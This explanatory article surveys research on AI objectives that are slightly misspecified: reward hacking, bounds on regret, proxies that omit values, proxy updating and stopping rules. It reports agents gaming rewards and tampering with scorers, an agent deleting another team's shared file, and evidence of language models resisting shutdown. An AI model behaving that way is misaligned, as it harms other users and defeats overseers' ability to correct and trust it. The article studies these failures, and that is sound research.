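# When a slightly wrong AI objective is still good enough: robustness to misspecification and the assumptions it needs

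## What it means for a slightly wrong objective to stay acceptable

An AI system that learns or plans needs its goal in a form it can compute, such as the points in a game, a reward for each step or a number for each answer. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the system pursues something close to it. An objective is robust to misspecification if a system that optimizes it hard still does acceptably by the goal its designers had in mind. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Some of the theorems are reassuring and others are worrying, usually because they make different assumptions.

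*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known failure, an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) interpreted the case as one of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. The rewards for hitting targets had made circling the better strategy by score, so more training would not have fixed the agent's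 behaviour.

Agents now do office and programming work, and they still exploit such gaps. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, lists how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the share of runs with cheating was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to make room in a shared build cache erased a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was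 4.1%), but far too small to explain the difference between the highest and lowest rates. A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm each episode does, which most of the theory tries to bound.

### The basic terms

The true objective is the function that scores outcomes or behaviour as the designers would want. Usually nobody has it in full. The proxy is the objective the system receives or learns instead. In the boat race, the proxy was the points and the true objective was something like finishing fast. Misspecification is any difference between the proxy and the true objective. The term also covers a difference between an assumed model and the process it describes, such as a wrong simulator.

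The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

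It often helps to forget the order of events and ask only where a policy spends its time. A policy's visit counts record how often, with later steps discounted, it is expected to take each action in each state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the technical name, occupancy measure, and multiply by $1-\gamma$ so that the counts add up to one. Writing them as $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, the value of a policy per step is then just the reward averaged over its visit counts:

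$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

So an error in the proxy affects a policy only in proportion to how often the policy encounters it. A human racer passes through the lagoon briefly, if at all, so the points there hardly affect the racer's total, but the circling agent spends nearly all its time there.

Regret is the true value lost by following a given policy and not the best one. A reference policy is a known, trusted behaviour, such as typical human driving, against which to compare a new policy or to which designers keep it close. Closeness needs a measure, and two are common. If $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities that the new policy and the reference policy give to the same item $x$, then

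$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\qquad \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the reference policy's. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, so it grows much faster when the ratio is large. If the reference policy takes some action once in a thousand times and the new policy takes it half the time, the KL divergence is about 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about 249. If the reference policy took that action only once in a million times, KL would be about 6.2 and chi-squared about 250,000.

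### The parts of a robustness claim

Nobody can prove or refute the claim "this proxy is good enough" without specifying how to measure error, which optimiser is used, the range of environments, and what counts as acceptable. They also need to specify whether the claim holds for every proxy of a certain kind, for some proxy, or with a stated probability.

The simplest measure of a proxy's error is its largest gap from the true reward anywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation between the two, computed over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the two reward functions as vectors and measures the angle between them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages the size of the gap over the places that the policy under study visits. These measures can give very different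 results for the same proxy. Some of the difference comes only from the units in which reward is measured. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged, as an exercise from a University of Washington course shows. A proxy that overstates every reward by exactly 5 therefore does no damage, even though its largest error is 5.

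*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts errors in a proxy objective into three kinds, using traffic planning as an illustration. A proxy may include the right concerns but weight them wrongly, for example by putting too much weight on commute time and too little on the hard acceleration that raises carbon emissions. It may use a different quantity to stand for the same concept. Or it may measure the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and may push congestion onto local streets.

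The same paper shows why a claim has to include an assumption about optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a system's behaviour is pushed towards a high proxy score. It trained agents on nine misspecified proxies across four simulated environments and scored them by the true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly as the agents' models grew in capacity. The same proxy can therefore pass every test with a small model and fail with a larger one. To account for optimisation pressure, one can assume the worst case, a perfect optimiser. One can also assume a particular algorithm, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* does when it bounds the true value lost under steepest ascent, or limit how far the policy moves from its reference.

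*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple bound of the last sort. If the proxy's error always lies in an interval of width $M$, then moving from the reference policy to a new one changes the average error by at most $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This holds because the average of a quantity with range $M$ can shift by at most $M$ times the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any event, and Pinsker's inequality caps that difference at $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. When both rewards lie between 0 and 1, $M$ is at most 2, so a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.2. At a KL divergence of 2, the cap is 2, which is already the largest possible change, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out. Even when the bound is not vacuous, it limits only the growth of the error, so the new policy may still do the task worse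 than the old one.

The same error in an objective can be harmless in one environment and ruinous in another. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The agent receives no reward in a common state, −1 for each step at an intermediate goal, and a large reward on reaching the final goal, after which it returns to the common state. A proxy might reasonably give some credit for being at the intermediate goal, since it leads to the final one. Suppose the final reward is 20, the proxy gives 1 at the intermediate goal instead of the true −1, and the agent typically needs 100 steps to leave the common state. By the proxy, going round the full circuit averages about 0.21 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal forever averages 1. An agent that optimises the proxy therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average that any policy can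 get in this environment. If leaving the common state takes only 5 steps, the circuit averages 3 per step by the proxy, and optimising the same wrong reward produces the right behaviour. Van Roy shows more generally that if the proxy mixes any fixed share of anticipated value into the reward, however small, a large enough final reward and a long enough wait produce the worst outcome.

At least four standards of acceptability are in use. The strictest requires the proxy to rank all policies in the same order as the true objective. A weaker one requires small regret. Laidlaw and colleagues require the optimised policy to do no worse than the reference policy. They reason that a definition of failure needs a threshold, since optimising a proxy for a language model might produce mediocre answers, which few people would call a hacked objective. The most lenient standard requires only that there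 be no catastrophe, for instance that true value stay above some floor. A policy can meet either of the middle two standards without meeting the other. If the best possible value is 100, a policy worth 98 has small regret but is still a step down from a reference policy worth 99. When the reference policy is worth only 10, a policy worth 11 is an improvement, even though its regret is large.

Finally, the results differ in scope. A theorem about every proxy within some error covers even errors chosen by an adversary. A single counterexample, like Van Roy's, is enough to refute such a theorem, but it doesn't show how common the bad cases are. Claims that hold with a stated probability fall between these two. Lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara give one for an agent that knows its rewards but has to estimate from samples how its environment behaves. Given enough samples, with probability at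 least $1-\delta$ the estimated value of every policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its real value, and the policy that looks best then loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy. The number of samples required grows with the square of the number of states and with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, a factor of 100 million at $\gamma = 0.99$. The samples also have to cover every pair of state and action equally.

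### The uniform-error bound

The factor of 2 in that guarantee comes from the simplest positive result in the subject, which needs nothing beyond subtraction. Let $U$ be the true objective and $\hat U$ the proxy, and suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every possible outcome. Let $x^*$ be the truly best outcome and $\hat x$ the one that the proxy ranks highest. Then

$$U(\hat x)\;\ge\;\hat U(\hat x)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\hat U(x^*)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(x^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

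The first and last steps each apply the cap on the error to one of the two outcomes. The middle step holds because $\hat x$ maximises the proxy. So the optimiser loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value, since the proxy can overrate the outcome it chose and underrate the one it passed over by up to $\varepsilon$ each.

The factor of 2 in the bound cannot be improved. Suppose two outcomes have true values $2\varepsilon$ and 0, and a proxy gives $\varepsilon$ to both. Each error is exactly $\varepsilon$, but because the proxy scores are tied, an optimiser may choose the worse outcome and lose the full $2\varepsilon$. If an optimiser only comes within $\delta$ of the highest proxy score, its loss is at most $2\varepsilon+\delta$.

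For an agent that acts over many steps, suppose the proxy reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every state and action. The errors along any course of events then add up to at most $\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the proxy misjudges the value of any policy by no more than that. Now run the same three-step argument with policies in place of outcomes. The loss is at most

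$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy's value under the proxy differs from its true value by at most 1, and the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound on the loss reaches 100, so it no longer rules anything out. This is expected, because a proxy that assigns 0.5 to everything is within 0.5 of any true reward in this range and carries no information about it.

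This is a very strong robustness claim because it guarantees small regret for every proxy within the error bound, in every environment, even against an optimiser of unlimited power. It also holds when designers restrict the agent to certain policies. Stanford University's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions*, a worked exercise from a reinforcement-learning course, splits the loss in that case into two parts. The first is how far the best allowed policy falls short of the best policy overall, and the second is twice the proxy's largest error on any allowed policy. The exercise credits the general version to Arumugam and colleagues (2018). Forbidding the policies on which the proxy's error is largest shrinks the second part but may enlarge the first.

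Van Roy's example, in which a proxy that was wrong in only one state led to the worst possible result, is consistent with the bound. The proxy gave a reward of 1 where the true reward was −1, an error of 2, so the bound permits a loss of 4 per step. The best policy in that environment earns about 0.19 per step and the worst earns −1. An error of 2 seems small next to a reward of 20, but it is large next to what the agent can earn per step, because the reward of 20 comes so rarely. The same problem arises in any task where success is rare. If an agent can earn a reward of 1 only once in every 100 steps, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ its best policy is worth less than 2 in total, so a policy that earns nothing still satisfies a guarantee of losing at most 2. For the bound to be useful, $\varepsilon$ has to be small compared with the differences in value between policies.

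### Why the assumption is rarely available

The proof requires the error to be small in every state the optimiser can reach, but designers can measure error only on data from existing behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same problem with hand-written proxies. A designer who wants traffic to flow imagines ordinary human driving, notices that higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, and rewards average speed. This choice is sound under ordinary driving. But they found that in many realistic cases like this one, the proxy can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no useful $\varepsilon$ exists.

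A proxy learned from human judgements can still reward the wrong behaviour. Van Roy recounts an experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which people compared short clips of the game Montezuma's Revenge and a program fitted a reward function to their choices. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People presumably preferred clips in which the player was getting closer to the key, but the fitted reward gave credit for the climb itself, and the trained agent stopped at the top of the ladder. Clark and Amodei had already warned that a reward function built from a neural network could contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that correspond to no sensible goal. A test set is unlikely to reveal such a region. If the reference behaviour produces a certain kind of answer once in a million times, a test set of 10,000 answers will miss it 99 times out of 100. Testing therefore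 establishes only that the average error is small, which is a far weaker premise than a small error everywhere.

The premise does ask for more than the proof needs. Write $L(\pi)$ for the average size of the error over the visit counts of a policy $\pi$, the measure in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. If $\pi^*$ is the truly best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that maximises the proxy, the three-step argument gives

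$$J(\pi^*,R)-J(\hat\pi,R)\;\le\;L(\pi^*)+L(\hat\pi).$$

The proxy can be very wrong in states that neither policy visits and still be acceptable. But nobody knows beforehand which states either policy will visit, and $\hat\pi$ will tend to visit those where the proxy is too high.

The inequality is more practical if designers only require the optimised policy to be no worse than the reference policy. The same argument holds with the reference policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the optimised policy can fall short of the reference by at most the sum of their two average errors. Designers can estimate both errors by running the two policies and asking people to judge samples of their behaviour. But this means letting the optimised policy act before anyone knows whether it is acceptable. That is harmless for a boat in a video game, but in a shared build cache like the one in Gray Swan's test, the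 other team's file would be gone before anyone judged the policy.

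## Objectives that leave out something people value

Many proxies go wrong by leaving something out. Test scores leave out much of what schools are for, and a step count leaves out most of what makes a person healthy. Even if such a proxy measures everything it includes perfectly, it is off by whatever the missing part contributes, so its error is rarely small in the sense of the uniform-error bound. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising such a proxy does harm. The answer depends on which attributes the proxy includes and how the attributes compete for resources, not on the size of the error.

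Economists studied this problem in people before it was studied in AI. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) recounts an example from Holmström and Milgrom. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore serve the school better than pay based on test scores.

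### The model

A state of the world is a list of numbers $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, one for each attribute that people value. The true objective $U(s)$ rises whenever any attribute rises. A state is feasible if each attribute is at or above its lower bound $b_i$ and $c(s)\le 0$, where $c$ is a function that also rises with every attribute. Beyond some point, therefore, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Hadfield-Menell suggests interpreting the lower bounds as outside checks on the system, such as regulation or changes in users' behaviour.

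The proxy $\hat U$ depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. All three functions are continuous. The model assumes only that the optimiser moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states and that the proxy score eventually approaches its highest feasible level. Proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly need a different model, which *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) provides.

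Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The system ended up doing more harm than good whichever two attributes the designers rewarded.

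If every lower bound is 0, the best state puts each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the sum of revenue and engagement ends with those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of about 14.1.

### Why the omitted attributes fall to their minimum

The paper's first theorem is that whenever optimisation settles at a state $s^*$ that maximises the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there.

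To see why, suppose some omitted attribute $k$ were still above its lower bound at $s^*$. Lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy doesn't depend on $k$, but the cost goes down. That leaves room to raise some included attribute $j$ by a small amount $\delta$. Writing $e_i$ for one unit of attribute $i$,

$$c(s^*-\varepsilon e_k+\delta e_j)\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad \hat U(s^*-\varepsilon e_k+\delta e_j)>\hat U(s^*).$$

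The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so $s^*$ was not the maximum after all.

This proof depends on the assumption that the attributes draw on the same resources. If community well-being used up nothing that revenue also needs, lowering it would free no resources, so maximising the proxy would not push it down. How much people value the omitted attribute makes no difference, because, as Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the proof never uses the true objective. It therefore also applies to a proxy that nobody values for itself but that is usually correlated with something people do value. If people value $x$ and the proxy is $y$, maximising $y$ drives $x$ to its minimum, however strongly the two were correlated beforehand.

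The fall to the very bottom does depend on an optimiser that responds only to the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, guided partly by an evaluation that covers only some of them and partly by the true objective. Qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they ideally would, but they may still get some. Suppose two qualities matter equally, and each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers one of them at its true weight, and the agent follows the evaluation and the true objective in equal parts. The omitted quality then gets a fifth of the effort instead of half, but total value is only about 5% below the best possible. Wang and Huang prove that some loss always occurs. They measure it against the ideal allocation,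 so such an agent may still be a large improvement on what people had before.

### When the loss has no limit

An omitted attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say themselves. Their second theorem adds a condition under which it can be as bad as one likes. For every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{s : c(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or bad. The lower bounds $b_i$ play no part in this condition.

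The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if, for any level $u$, however low, any proxy, and any attribute $k$ that the proxy omits, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or less if the lower bound of $k$ is low enough.

The main direction of the proof uses the same swap as before. Compactness guarantees that, among all states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score. If the lower bound of $k$ is low enough, one can reduce $k$ slightly from that state and use what this frees to increase an included attribute. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least $u$. An optimiser that keeps approaching the maximum proxy score must therefore eventually exceed the score of every state worth at least $u$, and from then on every state it reaches is worth less than $u$.

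Compactness typically holds because of diminishing returns. It is guaranteed if resource use and utility are each a sum of separate terms for each attribute, if raising an attribute by one unit always takes at least some fixed amount of resources, and if the utility gained from each further unit of resources spent on the same attribute falls toward zero.

Neth illustrates the theorem with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x+y$, the constraint is $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. The best state has $x=y\approx 3.32$, for a total of about 6.64. Maximising the proxy pushes $y$ to its lower bound $b$ and $x$ to $\log_2(20-2^b)$. True utility is then about 4.25 if $b=0$, −0.7 if $b=-5$, and −95.7 if $b=-100$. Lowering $b$ further adds almost no happiness, since $x$ can never exceed 4.33, but the proxy score still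 rises slightly each time.

### Two objections to the theorem

In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the result more strongly than they prove it. They write that optimising a fixed incomplete proxy from any initial state "eventually leads the principal to be arbitrarily worse off", where the principal is the person the system serves. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell likewise says that people end up worse off than when they started. Neth objects that the theorem implies neither claim about any particular world. The theorem covers worlds with different lower bounds on the attributes, and shows that the outcome is bad where a bound is low enough. In a single world the bounds are fixed, so true utility can't fall below its value when every attribute is at its minimum.

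In the two-attribute example, suppose both lower bounds are 0, so that maximising the proxy ends at a true utility of about 4.25. If the world starts at $(3,3)$, true utility drops from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at $(2,2)$, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off even though the objective was wrong. Compactness holds in both cases. The second world improves because beauty cannot fall below 0. With a lower bound of −0.3, it would also have ended up worse.

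The content recommender has the same weakness. If revenue and engagement start at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, the total falls from 18 to about 14.1. If all four start at 3, it rises from 12 to about 14.1. This example doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting them. The model requires resource use to rise with every attribute, but under a limit on the sum of squares, an attribute at −3 uses as much as one at 3. Lowering an omitted attribute below 0 therefore frees no resources for revenue and engagement. The total ends at about 14.1 however far below zero the lower bounds are, so the unlimited loss in the theorem can't occur.

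Neth also objects that compactness excludes every true objective that is bounded below, meaning that it never falls under some value $m$. If $U(s)\ge m$ for every state, then the set in the compactness condition at level $m$ contains every state with $c(s)\le 0$. That set is unbounded, because lowering an attribute only reduces the cost, so an attribute can be lowered forever without leaving the set.

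This excludes a great deal. It rules out, for instance, any objective that scores outcomes between 0 and 1. It also makes the condition depend on something that shouldn't matter. Take the same two attributes and replace the true utility $x+y$ by

$$\sigma(x+y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states. The best state is still the one with $x=y\approx3.32$, the proxy still leads to the same corner, and from $(3,3)$ that corner is still a step down. Yet compactness held before the change and fails after it.

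No version of the theorem could cover bounded objectives, because an objective that never falls below $m$ can't become arbitrarily low. The proof is sound, but the problem is the choice of conclusion. People about to give a proxy to an AI system want to know whether they will end up worse off than they are now, which can happen whether or not there is a limit to how bad things can get.

### Neth's balance conditions

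Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that apply to a given world, including its lower bounds. Both build on the first theorem, which shows that maximising the proxy minimises everything the proxy omits, so it only remains to determine whether that outcome is bad.

*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. The proxy's maximum has every omitted attribute at its minimum, so it can't be one of these states. Optimising the proxy therefore always leaves some regret, though it may be tiny.

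*Actual Balance* is stronger than Minimal Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum in the starting state, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The proxy's maximum is therefore worse than the starting state. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance because the best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state, so it can't have that attribute at its minimum.

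In the happiness and beauty example with lower bounds of 0, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, because the best state has $y\approx 3.32$. Actual Balance holds from $(3,3)$, since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails from $(2,2)$. Neth also defines a loss for each condition. Ideal proxy loss is the regret, about 2.4 here. Actual proxy loss is how much worse the proxy's maximum is than the starting state. It is 1.75 from $(3,3)$ and −0.25, a small gain, from $(2,2)$. People should find and maximise the true objective if doing so would lose them less value than the ideal proxy loss.

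Neither condition is true of every proxy. Suppose the constraint is $x+y\le 5$, true utility is $x+2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Giving up a unit of $x$ allows one more unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much, so the proxy and true utility are both highest when $x$ is at its minimum, whatever the lower bounds are. Compactness fails here, but Neth gives another example in which it holds and the two still reach their maximum at the same state. The true objective and proxy are the same as before, the lower bounds are 0 and the constraint is $2^{x+3}+2^y\le 20$. Raising $x$ now uses so much of the available resources that, even at the proxy's maximum, the same resources add more true utility when used to raise $y$. A world can therefore satisfy the condition of the original theorem and still have an incomplete proxy whose maximum also maximises true utility.

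The balance conditions also require less of the true objective. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so compressing utility into the range from 0 to 1 affects neither condition.

It is harder to establish whether Actual Balance holds in practice. The harm follows almost immediately from the condition, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the condition holds. Neth argues that it does because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of publications could perhaps accept slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for significance falling to its minimum. This is plausible for a department doing good work, but the argument is much weaker where the starting point is poor, as $(2,2)$ is in the example.

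Actual Balance can also fail when the proxy does harm. If the content recommender starts with all four attributes at 4, for a total of 16, maximising revenue and engagement lowers the total to 14.1. But if only well-being falls to 0, the other three can rise to about 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3. The same is true of diversity, so Actual Balance fails. It requires the loss of a single omitted attribute to be enough to make things worse, whereas the optimiser minimises all of them at once. To predict harm, it is enough to know that every state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum is worse than the starting state.

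### Updating the proxy

All of these results concern an optimiser that pursues a fixed proxy to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people instead check the current state of the world at regular intervals, then either give the system a new proxy or switch it off.

Updating the objective does not by itself guarantee a gain. Before the next check, a system could raise an included attribute slightly while greatly reducing an omitted one. If people plan for the worst case, their best choice is to switch the system off immediately, which gains them nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this is needed to increase an included one.

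Whether a small step then helps depends on which attributes the proxy includes. Define the sensitivity of attribute $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial c/\partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of cost when that attribute rises slightly. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity and values them as the true objective does, an efficient system moves resources from where they do less good to where they do more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, every such step that raises the proxy score also raises true utility.

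Suppose maximising happiness has brought the two-attribute world to $(4,2)$. Raising $x$ there takes four times the resources needed to raise $y$ by the same amount, so giving up 0.01 of $x$ allows about 0.04 more of $y$. People should now make $y$ the proxy. The system will then move back towards the best state, where the two sensitivities are equal. Unless people intervene there, it will continue to the opposite corner, where there is beauty but no happiness and true utility is again 4.25. The guarantee therefore also requires the system to change the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy.

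With many attributes, the process can stall before it reaches the best state. To reach it, the proxy has to pair the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one, and the system has to hold every other attribute constant while it trades between the two. The proof also assumes compactness, diminishing returns and rising costs. In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), Hadfield-Menell makes the more modest claim that a proxy may not define what people want in the long run, but can provide "local directions of improvement" if people update it fast enough.

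Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack certain measurements, and the remedy requires those same measurements. The attributes that belong in the proxy change from state to state, so people must be able to measure any of them. To find the sensitivities, people must know how true utility responds to each attribute, which amounts to measuring true utility. The version of the remedy that reaches the best state also requires the system to hold some attributes constant, and these may be impossible to observe.

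The objection is decisive when nobody can measure an attribute, but it has less force when measurement is possible and merely expensive. A company might be unable to assess its users' well-being every hour but able to survey them every few months. If a survey showed that well-being had become the most sensitive attribute, that would be a good reason to change the proxy. Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent the failure. But the speed requirement then becomes severe, because a system that people check every few months has to change the world slowly enough for those checks to be sufficient.

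### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own proposal, "chill optimization", asks for less information. People build the best proxy they can and let the system optimise it. They don't need to measure every attribute, or to know how good the world is, but only whether it is getting better or worse. When it starts to get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives its stopping point from geometry instead of from watching the outcome.)

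This works well in the happiness and beauty example. Starting from $(2,2)$, an efficient system can raise $x$ to 4 without changing $y$, because the world wasn't using all its resources. True utility rises from 4 to 6. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty, and true utility falls towards 4.25. People who stop the system as soon as true utility starts to fall keep a total of 6, not far below the best possible 6.64.

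They do have to be prompt, because by the time $x$ reaches 4.2, true utility has dropped to about 4.9 and more than half of the gain is gone. Neth notes that the effects of optimising a proxy may be delayed, in which case the decline would become visible only after much of the damage was done. The rule only limits how long the decline continues. It doesn't guarantee any improvement, since a bad proxy can make things worse from the first step.

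It also assumes that people can tell whether true utility is rising or falling, which is difficult when they can't measure part of it. Even if they can tell, they may not know why. A natural disaster or a hostile actor could lower true utility while the system was doing good, and people would then stop the system because of a decline it didn't cause. An outside improvement could also hide harm the system was doing.

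Finally, the system has to let people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but notes that it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still thinks that ensuring an AI system accepts being switched off is a more tractable problem than constructing the best proxy for every state of the world.

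## Objectives that are right almost everywhere

A proxy can match the true objective in nearly every situation and still lead to disaster because of the few where it is wrong. Before there were theorems about this worry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about risks from advanced AI, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth".

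Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience forever. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, so it feels that it has helped a friend without having helped anyone. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be.

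All three examples omit a value entirely, like the missing attributes in the previous section. A small error in a value that is present may be far less harmful. *On the fragility of values*, a short essay on the same thesis, gives a toy model in which the true objective is the minimum of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. Leaving autonomy out of the proxy would probably reduce true value to zero. By the uniform-error bound, adding an error between 0 and 1 to the full objective would reduce true value by at most 1 unit, which is trivial if a good world has a value of 1,000.

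So whether value is fragile depends on what "slightly wrong" means. Cross and colleagues prove theorems about two other meanings. In one, the proxy is right, or nearly right, in almost every state of the world. In the other, the proxy includes everything people value but trades these things off at the wrong rates.

### What counts as a catastrophic proxy

In this model, researchers train an agent until its proxy objective passes some test of similarity to the true one. They then deploy the agent, which optimises the world with ever greater power. Nobody corrects the proxy after deployment.

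In this model, an optimiser takes a proxy $\hat U$, a starting probability distribution $p$ over states of the world, and a number $k\ge 0$ that represents optimising power. It returns a new distribution, $\Omega_k(\hat U,p)$, which equals $p$ when $k=0$. As $k$ rises, the expected proxy score never falls. As $k$ grows without limit, the expected score approaches its highest possible value, and the probability of ending up in a state that scores below any fixed level short of that value shrinks to zero.

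These last two properties are equivalent when scores are bounded, as they are in all the theorems. With unbounded scores, one can hold without the other, because an optimiser could raise the average by giving a tiny probability to better and better states while leaving nearly all the probability on worthless ones.

The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, makes the probability of each state proportional to $p(x)\,e^{k\hat U(x)}$, so probability shifts smoothly towards high-scoring states as $k$ increases. Another optimiser puts all its probability on a single top-scoring state as soon as $k$ exceeds zero.

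With $U$ as the true objective, a proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\;\mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(\hat U,p)}[U]\;\le\;\eta$$

for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all states a chance. In words, no matter how the optimising happens, expected true value ends up no higher than $\eta$. The level $\eta$ has to be below the best achievable value, since otherwise even the true objective would qualify. If $\eta$ is the lowest level that true value can take, the proxy is simply catastrophic. Cross and colleagues call the gap between the best achievable value and $\eta$ the maximum regret, but $\eta$ caps true value from above, so this gap is in fact the least that people will lose.

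The definition is demanding because a proxy counts as catastrophic only if every optimiser of it produces the bad result. Suppose a proxy gives its top score to both the best state and the worst one. Some optimisers will go to the best state, so the proxy isn't catastrophic, even though others will go to the worst. Proving that no catastrophic proxy exists is therefore weaker than proving safety.

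### Worlds with finitely many states

The simplest theorems concern a world with $N$ states, where the true objective and the proxy each score every state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. The researchers' test guarantees that the two scores differ in at most a share $\beta$ of the states, though they can differ there by any amount.

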